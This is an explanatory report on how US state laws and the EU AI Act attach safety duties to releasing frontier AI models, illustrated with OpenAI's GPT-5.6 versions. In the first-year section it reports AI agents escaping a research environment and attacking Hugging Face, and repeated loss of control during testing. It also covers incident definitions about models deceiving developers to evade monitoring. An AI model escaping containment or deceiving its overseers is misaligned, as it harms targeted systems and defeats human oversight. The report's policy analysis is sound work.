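# Model Release as the Legal Trigger for AI Safety Duties

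## Models, versions and releases: the basic terms

Many government safety rules for advanced AI take effect when the company that built a model first makes it available to people outside the company. Such rules have a release trigger. They apply mostly to frontier models, the largest and most capable general-purpose systems, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude.

For example, California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires a developer to publish a transparency report on the model when it deploys a new frontier model or "a substantially modified version" of an existing one (statute quoted in the law firm Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk*, 2025). The report must be online by the time the developer deploys the model (DLA Piper, 2025).

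On 9 July 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol, then its flagship model, and published the *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), a long account of the model's tests and safeguards. Four weeks later the company changed the model. The new version gave shorter answers and made fewer factual errors, but OpenAI put it only in the Chat part of ChatGPT. The company explained in *Improving GPT‑5.6 Sol in ChatGPT* (2026) that the version in ChatGPT Work and in Codex, its coding tool, would stay the same. Two versions of GPT-5.6 Sol were then in use at once, and OpenAI began calling them "July" and "August" to tell them apart.

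OpenAI published a second card, *GPT-5.6 — August Updates* (2026). OpenAI ran the hacking tests on near-final copies of the new versions but skipped the tests for AI self-improvement, reasoning that the August Sol performed much like the July one. In simulated conversations about self-harm, the new Sol did significantly worse than the chat model it replaced. This result did not appear in online trials, and OpenAI committed to investigating it.

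It is harder to say whether California's law required a second document, because that depends on what "substantially modified" means. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, point out that large developers set their own criteria for this. Another company could make a similar change, judge it too small to count, and publish nothing. Such changes are routine. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026) is dated 5 May 2026, and the company updated that model too on 28 May, keeping the same name.

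### From training run to retirement

A model is a very large collection of numbers, called weights, that determine how it turns an input into an output. In the main training run, which produces the weights, a program has the model predict the next piece of text across an enormous body of material and adjusts the weights slightly after each error. OpenAI lists public internet data, material from partner organisations, and information from users and human trainers as training material for GPT-5.6.

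Engineers save copies of a model's weights during training. Each copy, called a checkpoint, is a complete model that anyone who has it can run. This lets a company start safety testing before training has finished, but the tested model may differ slightly from the one it ships. For the August hacking tests, OpenAI addressed this by stating that it had added no new training meant to advance cyber skills between the tested checkpoints and the launched models.

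Post-training follows the main run and changes the weights again. In fine-tuning, the model trains further on chosen examples. In reinforcement learning, it attempts tasks, a scoring process rates the attempts, and the weights shift towards whatever scored well. OpenAI's reasoning models learn through reinforcement learning to write out a long chain of thought before they answer. Models also learn much of what they should refuse during post-training. A developer can put an existing model through more post-training at any time, without another main run. The August Sol seems to be an example, as OpenAI describes training it to avoid romantic roleplay with teenagers, among other things.

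The remaining ways to change a model's behaviour leave the weights alone:

- **System prompt.** This is a set of standing instructions that the model receives ahead of the user's message. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, the company used it on 22 January 2026 to make GPT-5.2 Instant more conversational. GPT-5.6's rules on when to ask for confirmation while operating a computer also sit there, partly so that OpenAI can rewrite them quickly.
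- **Tools.** Web search, code execution and connections to other software decide what a model can do as well as what it can write. For its hacking tests OpenAI gives the model a Linux computer with common attack tools already installed. A score from a bare chat window would mean much less.
- **Computing power per answer.** A model can spend more or less effort on a question, and its results move accordingly, so the July card shows curves across effort levels where older cards gave single scores.
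- **Safety filters.** These are separate programs that watch the model or its conversations. On Sol, some of them read the model's internal activity and can stop an answer halfway through. Loosen such a filter and users get more out of exactly the same weights.

Developers' own practice suggests that a change of settings can sometimes be serious even when the weights stay the same. GPT-5.5 Pro has the same weights as GPT-5.5 but uses more computing power, in parallel, on each answer. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) generally applies results for one to the other, but reports separate tests of Pro where OpenAI thinks the setting could materially affect the risk.

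Models are often released in steps. OpenAI opened GPT-5.6 to a limited group on 26 June (OpenAI, *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol*, 2026) and made Sol available to paying users and software developers on 9 July. According to Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes*, a site that copies the company's notices, OpenAI plans to remove Sol from ChatGPT on 23 December 2026, about five and a half months after the July release. Retirement can also be partial. Sol will stay available after that date through Daybreak Blue, a programme for approved cybersecurity defenders, and GPT-4o left ChatGPT in February 2026 but remained in the API, the interface through which other companies' software calls a model.

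Models with open weights are an exception to this, because a developer cannot update or retire copies that other people hold. In August 2025, for example, OpenAI published the weights of gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b for others to run and customise on their own machines.

### What a name refers to

People use "model" for several different things. GPT-5.6 is a family of three models: Sol, Terra and Luna. A version, which developers often call a snapshot, is one fixed set of weights, so the July and August releases of Sol are two versions. The engineering facts don't determine whether they are also two models. The measured differences between them were modest. On prompts about biology with both peaceful and harmful uses, OpenAI graded 94.5% of the August version's answers as not unsafe, against 91.1% for July. Yet the company wrote that the August releases were "distinct from, and do not replace"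 the earlier ones, which sounds more like a new model than a revised one.

A product is the service people use, including its prompts, tools and filters, and it may draw on several models. In March 2026, ChatGPT began switching paying users who had reached their limit on GPT-5.4 Thinking to GPT-5.4 mini, a model that did not appear in the menu. According to Releasebot's copy of the notice, an update on 29 October changed GPT-6 in Chat for people on the free and cheapest plans, but for Plus and Pro subscribers it changed only the model that takes over when they run out of messages.

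Software developers specify a model by typing its name into their programs. Some names refer permanently to one version, while others are aliases that the company can redirect to new weights. The two kinds can look nearly identical. According to Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning*, claude-sonnet-4-6 always refers to a single snapshot, whereas claude-sonnet-4-5 is an alias for the most recent dated snapshot of that model. Google offers aliases ending in "latest" and promises two weeks' notice by email before it changes the version behind one. OpenAI's chat-latest points to whatever model ChatGPT currently uses. OpenAI's *Changelog* records new snapshots behind that name on 24 June, 6 August and 7 October 2026.

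A model's behaviour can change even under a permanent name. Anthropic warns that changes to the systems around a model, such as the request router, the safety classifiers and the sampling logic (which picks each next word), can produce minor differences in behaviour while the weights stay the same. Some differences are larger. OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna on 22 September 2026, and three days later it fixed a bug in how they encoded images. It kept the same names and advised customers who send images to rerun their evaluations.

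A legal duty that applies to "a model" could therefore apply to a family, a set of weights, a service or a label, and these change at different times.

### Who, what and when

Any law on frontier AI has to specify who it covers, what they must do, and when they must do it. SB 53 covers developers that use an extraordinarily high amount of computing power, according to an analysis for the California State Assembly. The law firm ZwillGen notes that some duties apply to all of these developers and others only to those with annual revenue above $500 million. The contents of the transparency report are part of what developers must do, and the release trigger is one way to set when they must do it.

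Whether a law covers a model and when the developer must act are easy to confuse, because the same fact can determine both. Suppose a law covers any model trained with more than a certain amount of computing power. A model comes under the law when its training passes that amount, but the developer may not have to do anything that day. If the only duty is to publish a report at release, the developer can go on training and using the model for months before it has to publish one.

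Legislators also use different terms for release. In the US state laws, to "deploy" a frontier model means to make it available to a third party for use, modification, copying or combination with other software, except where the purpose is mainly to develop or evaluate it. The EU term is "placing on the market", which means first making a model available on the Union market. Internal deployment means a company's use of a model for real work within the company, and the state laws' definition of "deploy" does not include it.

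Release can trigger four kinds of duty. The heaviest is a ban on release until the developer has met some condition, such as passing a test or obtaining an approval. Kwon and Casper describe such a ban in the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a bill introduced in the US Congress in September 2025, under which developers that did not comply with its evaluation programme could not deploy. A lighter duty requires the developer to test the model before release, but not necessarily to share the results. The third is a duty to notify government. For instance, companies that have signed the EU's Code of Practice must give the European AI Office a detailed Model Report when they place a model on the market. The fourth is a duty to publish, such as the one in SB 53. An earlier California law, according to the legislature's summary in CalMatters, requires developers of generative AI to post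 documentation about their training data each time they make a system, or a substantial modification of one, publicly available.

Laws often combine these duties, and the differences between them matter most for timing. A developer can satisfy a duty to publish a report "by the time" of deployment by putting the report and the model online at the same time, even if no outsider has read the report. If lawmakers want someone to be able to object before the public gets access, they need a ban or at least a waiting period.

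Events other than release can also trigger a duty. Most of the examples below come from Kwon and Casper's comparison of American and European rules, but the example for measured capability is a company's own policy.

| Trigger | The duty falls due when | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Release | outsiders first get access to the model | California's transparency report |
| Date | a set day arrives | quarterly summaries to regulators on risks from internal use, in California and New York |
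| Training milestone | training reaches a set stage or amount of computing power | evaluations under the EU Code of Practice as training compute crosses set thresholds |
| Measured capability | test results cross a line | OpenAI's "High" category for cybersecurity, which requires extra safeguards |
| Change | the developer alters the model or its surroundings enough | an updated Model Report in the EU after a model gains new tools |
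| Incident | something goes wrong | a report within 15 days in California, or 72 hours in New York |

Outsiders can check releases and dates. For the rest, a regulator mostly depends on what the developer chooses to look for and report.

Measured capability is perhaps the best trigger in principle, because it ties the duty directly to the danger. But a capability can't be measured without a test, so the rule needs a second trigger to determine when testing must happen. It also needs a way to handle mixed results. On biology, the August Sol passed OpenAI's warning line in three of four tests and scored 44% on the fourth, where the line was 54%. OpenAI treated it as High. For the more severe "Critical" category, OpenAI skipped one of three tests because the model had scored below the line on the other two, and under the company's majority rule the third could not change the outcome. Those choices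 are defensible, but legislators would have to make them in advance or leave them to the company.

A change trigger again raises the problem with "substantially modified". Kwon and Casper give the example of a system that its developer assesses in January and then adjusts every day through February. Each adjustment may be too small to count under the company's own criteria, but by March the adjustments together have produced a system with quite different abilities. Their example concerns internal systems, which have fewer fixed versions than public ones, but a public model could also change gradually under a single name.

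Incident triggers largely avoid this problem. If a serious accident triggers the duty, it matters little whether the August Sol is a new model. The drawback is that the duty begins only after the accident.

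## What the California, New York and Illinois laws require at release

Three US states have passed laws that attach duties to the release of a frontier model. Only California's SB 53 is in force; New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 take effect on 1 January 2027. Lawmakers in New York and Illinois copied most of their wording from California, so a close reading of SB 53 also explains much of the other two laws.

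### What counts as a release

Under California's SB 53, a model is "deployed" once even one paying customer has access to it in any form, including a chat service, an API or downloadable weights. AGORA, an online archive of AI laws, has the full wording in *California SB 53* (2025).

The exception covers access given "for the primary purpose of developing or evaluating" the model. Without it, a company that hired an outside laboratory to look for dangerous abilities would have to publish its own report before the laboratory had found anything. The word "primary" is hard to apply when access serves two purposes. If a bank gets a model a month early, uses it for ordinary work and sends the developer notes on what went wrong, it is both using and evaluating the model, and the statute has no test for which purpose is primary. The statute also doesn't define "third party". It defines "affiliate",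 a company under common control, only for adding up revenue, so it is unclear whether giving a model to a sister company is a release.

Some releases by covered companies fall outside the law. The duty applies only to a model whose training took more than 10^26 computing operations, including later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Companies also sell smaller models, some made by distillation, which means training a small model on the outputs of a large one. The law firm Cooley reports in *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* that New York's original act expressly covered models distilled from frontier models, but the amended version dropped this and followed California. A distilled model could therefore have much of a frontier model's ability and still reach customers without a report, unless a court decided that the larger model's training also counted toward the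 threshold.

### What the report must contain

Frontier developers of any size must publish their web address, a way for people to contact them, the model's release date, the languages it supports, the kinds of output it produces, its intended uses, and any general restrictions on its use. None of these items is about the model's dangers, so a small frontier developer could comply with a page of ordinary product information.

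Large developers, those with more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year, must add summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments, the results of those assessments, the extent to which outside evaluators took part, and the other steps they took to follow their safety frameworks. A developer may lawfully report that no outside evaluators took part.

AGORA's copy defines "catastrophic risk" narrowly, as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute, in a single incident, to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The harm must also come from one of three things: expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; a cyberattack or serious crime that the model commits without meaningful human oversight; or the model evading the control of its developer or user. The definition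 excludes most of what worries ordinary users. For example, OpenAI's August disclosure about self-harm conversations went beyond what SB 53 requires.

The developer can include the information in a longer document, such as a system card, instead of writing a separate one. The large labs were already publishing system cards with their main launches, so for them the rule mostly made an existing practice compulsory. A developer may redact what it needs to to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. It must then describe what kind of material it removed and why, as far as those concerns permit, and keep the unredacted version for five years.

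### What the developer decides for itself

SB 53 doesn't require any particular test before release, and it has no waiting period or approval step. The developer must publish the report on its own website but doesn't have to send it to a state agency. The four summaries cover assessments that the developer carried out under its own framework, so a developer whose framework provides for one short test has to summarize only that test.

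The law requires large developers to have a framework that covers ten topics, including how the company sets danger thresholds, uses outside assessors, and reviews test results when deciding whether to deploy. But the company only has to describe how it "approaches" these topics. The law sets no minimum standard for any of them.

A different clause gives the law some force at release by requiring a large developer to comply with the framework it has published. If a company commits in its framework to certain safeguards before it deploys a dangerous model, releasing that model without them breaks the law, and the state can enforce the commitment.

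A developer can also change its framework, but if the change is material it must publish the new version with a justification within 30 days. Read literally, this rule would let a company loosen a safeguard, release a model the next day and publish the change weeks later. That would be awkward in practice, because the report due at release must cover the steps taken under the framework, and another clause forbids materially misleading statements about compliance. A company can still lower its own standard shortly before a launch, provided it does so openly.

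Only the Attorney General can sue under SB 53, for at most $1 million per violation. That maximum is 0.2% of a year's revenue for a company that only just qualifies as large. The penalty clause applies only to large developers, so a smaller frontier developer must publish its seven items, but the law sets no fine if it doesn't.

### How New York and Illinois differ

New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* repeat California's release clause almost word for word. The table groups the main duties by what triggers them.

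| Falls due | Duty | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At release | Transparency report | from 2026 | from 2027 | from 2027, with machine-readable summaries |
| By the calendar | Review of the framework | yearly | yearly | yearly, with the framework itself due from 2028 |
| By the calendar | Summary of risk assessments on internal use | every three months, or on a reasonable schedule the developer sets | every three months, or on a schedule the regulator accepts | every three months, or on a schedule the regulator accepts |
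| By the calendar | Disclosure statement | none | every two years | every year |
| By the calendar | Independent audit | none | none | every year from 2028 |
| After an incident | Report to the state | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| After an incident | Warning of imminent danger to life | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |

Release triggers only one of these seven duties, but that duty is the only one through which the public learns about a particular model when it comes out. The internal-use summaries and incident reports are confidential.

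California and New York require nearly identical frameworks and transparency reports, and the law firm Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* treats them as identical. But New York requires a developer to describe "in detail" how it "handles" each topic, while California requires only a description of how it "approaches" them. A vague framework might therefore satisfy California's law but not New York's. No court has decided this, because the New York law isn't in force yet.

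New York's rulemaking power could matter more. The act creates an office inside the state's Department of Financial Services and authorises it to issue regulations, including further reporting or publication requirements. The office could probably prescribe a format for release reports, or specify how much detail a summary needs, without new legislation. It does not appear able to impose a waiting period, because the clause concerns information and not permission to release. California gave its agencies no comparable general power, as Cooley points out, and the body of the Illinois act grants none either.

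Both newer laws also have a registration rule. A large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state unless it has filed a disclosure statement and paid its share of the regulator's costs. This looks like a licence, but the statement covers only company names, addresses, major owners and three contact people. It contains nothing about any model, and the rule applies from the moment development begins, so it isn't really a release duty at all. The fine for failing to file is $1,000 a day plus the unpaid costs. (The Illinois drafters seem to have copied this clause closely. In both states it penalises operating a "large frontier model" without a filing, a term that neither act defines.)

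For the more serious violations, such as a missing transparency report or a failure to follow the developer's own framework, the maximum penalty in both states is $1 million the first time and $3 million after that. New York's original act would have set these maximums at $10 million and $30 million, banned the deployment of models that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and required a yearly audit. The amendment that Governor Kathy Hochul signed on 27 March 2026 lowered the penalties and removed the ban and the audit requirement.

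Illinois brought back the audit requirement with SB 315, which Governor J.B. Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* describes it as the first state law to require independent audits of this kind. A large developer must hire an outside auditor every year, starting on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after it first qualifies as large, whichever is later. Neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's payment can't depend on the result. The auditor gets access to everything reasonably necessary, including the unredacted versions of published documents. Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy.

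The audit covers compliance with the whole section of the act that deals with frameworks and transparency reports. An auditor could therefore compare a release report with the test results behind it. The release clauses themselves give nobody outside the company that right. But the auditor checks whether the developer followed its framework, so a developer that followed a weak framework would pass. A model that spends less than six months in ChatGPT, as OpenAI plans for GPT-5.6 Sol, could also be introduced and removed between two annual audits.

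Illinois made two smaller changes to the release clause. It widened the exception in "deploy" to cover access mainly for "researching" the model, so a developer could give a university team an early copy to study without having to produce a report. It also required large developers' summaries to be machine-readable, which should make models easier to compare. In 2027 a large developer must summarise the assessments it made under its framework, but Illinois doesn't require it to have a framework until 2028. This gap will rarely matter, because California already requires a framework from the same companies.

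### After an incident

All three states use the same definition of a "critical safety incident", and none of its four parts depends on release:

- someone gains access to a model's weights, alters them or steals them, and this results in death or injury
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm
- the developer loses control of a model and this causes death or injury
- a model deceives its developer in order to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk. This doesn't count if it happens in a test designed to provoke such behaviour.

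California gives developers 15 days to report an incident after "discovering" it. Illinois gives them 72 hours after they learn facts that support a reasonable belief that one has occurred. New York also gives 72 hours, starting either then or when the developer determines that there was an incident. The "reasonable belief" wording makes it hard for a company to put off its report by taking a long time to investigate.

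### The first year in California

OpenAI's launches show the release trigger working as written. On 5 February, five weeks after SB 53 took effect, the company released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, and published its *GPT‑5.3‑Codex System Card* (2026). The card gives the company's risk ratings, including "High" for biology and less than High for AI self-improvement. OpenAI later published cards for both versions of GPT-5.6 Sol.

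The first public accusation came within days of the February launch of GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model that OpenAI rated High for cybersecurity. OpenAI's framework requires extra safeguards for such models, meant to keep them from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding what they can do. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had broken its own framework by releasing the model without these safeguards (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*, Fortune).

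OpenAI replied that it had complied. It interprets the framework as requiring the safeguards only when high cyber ability occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently over extended periods, and it said that GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown such autonomy. It conceded that the framework's wording was ambiguous and said it had tried to clarify it in the safety report published with the model. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, read the same documents and did not find them ambiguous.

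OpenAI and its critics disagree about what the framework required and whether the model lacked long-range autonomy. On the first question, the critics have a fair point about procedure. If OpenAI knew the wording was unclear, it could have amended the framework before the launch, as SB 53 allows. Instead it explained its interpretation in the document that came with the release. On the second, OpenAI told Fortune that it has no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy and relied on proxy tests and the judgement of its own staff. The Midas Project noted that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model had already topped benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. OpenAI also promotes the new model for "long-running tasks" in the system card, although working for a long time while a user steers is not the same as working alone. This evidence makes a violation plausible but does not prove it.

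Nobody disputes that OpenAI published its report on time. It is accused of breaking its own framework, which SB 53 requires it to follow, and the framework's ambiguity may help OpenAI less than it seems. SB 53 excuses a misleading statement if it was made in good faith and was reasonable in the circumstances, but it has no such exception for breaking a framework, so a court would still have to decide what the framework meant. The Attorney General's office declined to confirm or deny that it was investigating. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, called the possible violation "especially embarrassing" because SB 53 sets such a low bar.

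In a much larger case, in July 2026, agents running on unreleased experimental OpenAI models escaped from a research environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The attack lasted about two and a half days, according to the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, and OpenAI claims that it learned of the attack only when Hugging Face contacted it. OpenAI hadn't deployed the models, so it owed no transparency report on them. Pho (2026) reported in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* that SB 53 did not apply, which Scott Wiener, who wrote the bill as a state senator, considers a mistake.

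The incident clause comes closer to covering the attack than the release clause does. The attack took place during testing, but that alone doesn't rule out the fourth kind of incident, because the exclusion covers only tests designed to provoke deception of the developer. Whether the attack qualifies depends on whether the agents deceived OpenAI to get past its controls or just found a way out of a badly secured environment, and on whether this showed a greater risk of catastrophe. The same question arises in less serious cases. The Attorney General's complaint says OpenAI admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. California's Office of Emergency Services must publish its first annual summary of critical safety incidents by 1 January 2027, but an episode that injures nobody and involves no deception may never appear in it.

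Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI on 16 November. The complaint's caption cites California's unfair competition and public nuisance laws, not SB 53. Unfair competition law also covers business practices that are unlawful under other statutes, so a breach of SB 53 could still be relevant. Bonta alleges, among other things, that OpenAI failed to follow its own internal policies, a claim close to one the Midas Project made in February. The suit concerns how OpenAI tested its models, which happens before SB 53's release duties apply.

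The Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* announced that 15 states were seeking answers about the breach. It says OpenAI "released" the experimental model, while California's account is that the agents should never have left the research environment. Under SB 53, whether the company owed the public a report depends on whether the model was released.

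### Who checks the reports

In November 2026 the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank, published *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a long guide to putting SB 53 into practice. According to the guide, companies hold most of the expertise, so the state trusts them to design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence, while government bodies verify their claims. The disclosures are also meant to give lawmakers better evidence for later rules.

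*Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), argues that the law has no systematic way to verify compliance, and that enforcement will depend on press reports, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions. The statute's text supports this criticism for transparency reports. It requires the Office of Emergency Services to review incident reports and protects employees who work on catastrophic risk if they report a danger, but it gives no official the job of reading a transparency report or comparing it with the tests it summarises. The February dispute began when a watchdog group read OpenAI's documents, much as ARI predicted.

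The Attorney General can demand records, but getting them may take time. In *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*, Johnson (2026) reported for CyberScoop that Bonta accuses OpenAI of answering subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. This is Bonta's side of a lawsuit that has only just begun.

Ziosi and the other Carnegie writers say California will need to build on SB 53 by strengthening its capacity to evaluate models, making sure the government receives enough information about serious incidents, and preparing for AI that fully automates AI research. They list several open questions, including which companies the law should cover, how detailed frameworks should be and how officials should sort incoming incident reports. They also expect many governments to want confidence that a model has had proper safety testing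 before they allow its deployment. SB 53 provides less assurance than that because developers don't need the state's approval to deploy a model. Since working on the report, one of the writers has joined the Office of Emergency Services and another has joined Anthropic.

California has adopted legislation, separate from SB 53, that the governor's office says sets the country's first standards for independent audits and assessments of AI, according to CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*. SB 53 also provides for a yearly review. By 1 January 2027 the state's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer", taking into account how easily outsiders can verify who is covered. The list of definitions to review does not include "deploy" or "substantially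 modified".

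## What the European Union requires before and after a model is placed on the market

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 also ties duties to release, but companies must give a regulator some information before release and for as long as the model stays on sale. The European Commission, the EU's executive, enforces the rules for general-purpose models through its AI Office. Companies can show compliance by following a voluntary Code of Practice, which contains most of the detail about timing.

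### What counts as placing on the market

The Act defines placing a model on the market as supplying it in the Union for the first time, whether for payment or free, for distribution or use "in the course of a commercial activity". The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) give examples, including an API, a public download, a copy on a customer's own servers, a website chatbot and a phone app. They also include some uses inside a company, such as running a process essential to a service for outsiders.

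A developer can place a model on the EU market without selling anything there. Suppose an American lab licenses a model to an American software firm, which builds it into an app and launches the app in France. The Commission treats the lab as the model's provider unless the lab has clearly ruled out use in the Union. If it has, the software firm takes on the provider's duties instead.

The Act's duties for general-purpose models fall on "providers", and a company becomes a provider only by placing a model on the market. All providers must have a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data, and most must also keep technical documentation and inform the firms that build on their models. Further duties apply to models with systemic risk, meaning the most advanced ones, even if the provider publishes the weights. The Act presumes a model is in this group if its training took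 more than 10^25 computing operations, a tenth of California's threshold. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, providers of these models must evaluate them, assess and mitigate systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model and its hardware against attack.

One duty applies well before release. A company must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will pass the threshold. Because companies plan their computing budgets in advance, the Commission expects them to estimate before the main training run whether a model will pass. The Commission may therefore hear of a model months before anyone outside the company can use it. But the notice only has to give the amount of computing power, to two significant figures, and how the company estimated it, so the Commission does not learn from it what the model can do.

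The Act is unclear about the period between that notice and the launch. Its definition of a general-purpose model excludes models that companies use for research, development or prototyping before placing them on the market. On a strict reading, no duty applies to a model until launch, so a model that never launches has none. Yet the Act's preamble calls for providers to take appropriate measures "along the entire model's lifecycle". One way to reconcile the two is to read the Act as requiring a company to have done the earlier work properly by the day it launches. It would still be unclear what the Commission could do about a model that is in the laboratory and may never launch.

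### When a model's life begins

Under the Commission's guidelines, a model's life begins when its large pre-training run starts. Anything the developer does to the model after that, before or after launch, is part of the same life and does not create a new model. If a different company modifies the model, the Commission applies a separate test based on computing power. The guidelines are not binding, because only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them.

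On this reading, the July and August versions of GPT-5.6 Sol are one model, assuming OpenAI built both from the same pre-training run. This largely settles whether two versions are the same model, a question California's law leaves to the developer. The difficulty is that a company can place a given model on the market only once, so the August launch would not trigger the duties due at placement a second time. The same would be true of a far more capable version produced a year later by putting the old weights through heavy reinforcement learning.

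The Commission treats the main duties as continuous. Developers must keep their documentation up to date and must assess and mitigate systemic risks throughout the model's life, with more thorough work at regular intervals and before key decisions. The guidelines don't specify the intervals or the decisions, but the Code specifies some of them.

The broad definition of a model may also help companies with older models. Providers of models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply, and the Commission adds that this "covers such models throughout their entire lifecycle". This wording is ambiguous, so a developer could argue that a version it trained in 2026 from a 2025 base still has the extra time. The guidelines don't rule out this argument, though the AI Office might well resist it for a frontier model.

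The Commission lists distillation among the techniques that make it difficult to tell where one model ends and another begins. When a developer adds up the computing power behind a distilled model, it has to include the computing power used to generate the training data if that data isn't public, but not what was used to train the larger parent model. A distilled model could therefore stay under the threshold, as it could in California.

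### What signatories must do before launch

The Code's Safety and Security chapter applies to models with systemic risk. Independent experts appointed by the Commission wrote it, and the Commission published the final version on 10 July 2025. The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces the full text.

A signatory begins with a safety framework, which it must confirm by getting the required approvals inside the company. It must do this within four weeks of notifying the Commission about a model and at least two weeks before placing that model on the market. It must give the AI Office an unredacted copy within five business days of confirming the framework, so the office should have it about a week before customers have the model. This deadline matters more for a company launching its first model of this size than for OpenAI or Google, which already have frameworks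 and are probably little affected.

Under Measure 1.2, the company then runs lighter tests at "trigger points" throughout the model's life. It chooses these points and must justify them in its framework. They can depend on the date, the amount of training so far, the stage of development, who has access, the computing power used per answer, or the tools the model can use. For example, a company might run an automated set of hacking problems every time it gives the model a new tool. These tests don't have to meet the chapter's full quality standards, but worrying results should lead to a deeper assessment. This is a sensible use of limited testing resources, but a company can choose trigger points that are far apart.

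Before placing the model on the market, the company must complete a full assessment. It identifies the systemic risks, analyses each one and decides whether they are acceptable. If they are not, it adds safeguards and goes through the process again. Every signatory must cover four risks:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents
- loss of human control over the model
- large-scale cyberattacks
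- manipulation of large populations or of powerful decision-makers

The company must also consider other risks, and public mental health is one of the chapter's examples. Problems like the August Sol's poor results in self-harm conversations, which fall outside SB 53, could be covered by the Code, but only if OpenAI had identified mental health as a systemic risk of its model.

The chapter is much more specific about testing than any of the three state laws. Evaluators must try to draw out the model's abilities at least as well as a realistic attacker could, and must have suitable access to it, including the version with the fewest safeguards. The chapter gives 20 business days as a suitable testing period for most risks. Independent outside evaluators must take part unless the company looked for qualified ones early and failed to appoint any, or unless the model counts as "similarly safe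 or safer" (covered below).

Under Measure 4.2, a signatory may not go ahead unless it has determined that the risks are acceptable. This is formally a ban on release, but the company applies it to itself, using criteria it wrote.

### The Model Report

The company sets all this out in a Model Report for the AI Office. The report must include the relevant test results, with at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, so that officials can see what the model did. It also includes the system prompt and describes the versions on offer and how their risks and safeguards differ. The company must justify its view that the risks are acceptable and list the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would fail.

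Measure 7.7 requires the company to give the AI Office the report no later than the day it places the model on the market, with no redactions except those that national security law requires. The company may deliver the report up to 15 business days late if the AI Office considers that it is acting in good faith and if it sends an interim report without delay. The interim report must contain the reasons for going ahead and any information about wider changes in the risk landscape, but it doesn't need to contain the test results. The company must still finish the assessment before launch, but the public could be using the model for about three weeks before the regulator sees the evidence that it is safe.

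The public learns less from this process than the AI Office does. Signatories must publish a summary of the Model Report only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or mitigate systemic risks. For companies that also operate in California, SB 53's transparency report gives the public some of the missing information.

### Monitoring after launch

Measure 3.5 requires signatories to carry out post-market monitoring, the EU's term for collecting evidence about a product in use, from a model's launch until its retirement. Signatories use the evidence to judge whether the risks are still acceptable and whether the Model Report needs an update. The chapter suggests methods including user feedback, bug bounties, watching public forums for patterns of misuse, and monitoring what outsiders can't see, such as a model's hidden chain of thought. It doesn't require any particular one. A company that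 runs its own chatbot has to monitor the model as part of that product.

Signatories must also give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to the most capable version on the market and to the matching version with the fewest safeguards. They may not retaliate against evaluators who follow the rules or normally delay publication of the findings by more than 30 business days. This could be one of the chapter's most useful provisions, because it lets people with no stake in the launch look for what the company missed. But the company decides how many evaluators are "adequate" and publishes the selection criteria.

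Incident reports have their own deadlines, which start when the company learns of its model's involvement. It has two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for other serious harm. All but the first are longer than New York's 72 hours, but the EU's range of incidents is wider, since it includes serious harm to a person's mental health.

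### When a change requires a new assessment

Measure 7.6 is the main reason to regard the Code as more than a set of release rules. A signatory must update its Model Report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has "materially undermined" its justification for accepting the risks. The chapter gives five examples of such grounds:

- One of the conditions that the company listed in its own report has come true.
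- The model's capabilities, tendencies or means of acting have changed materially, or will do so, for instance through further post-training, new tools or more computing power per answer.
- People are using the model in materially different ways, or companies are building it into materially different systems.
- A serious incident or near miss has involved this model or a similar one.
- New developments cast doubt on the earlier assessment, such as a much better method of testing.

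These grounds can apply even if the company hasn't changed the weights. The second example covers cases like GPT-5.5 Pro, which uses extra computing power. Some grounds can arise when the company has done nothing, because its customers have found a new use for the model or researchers have shown that its tests were poor.

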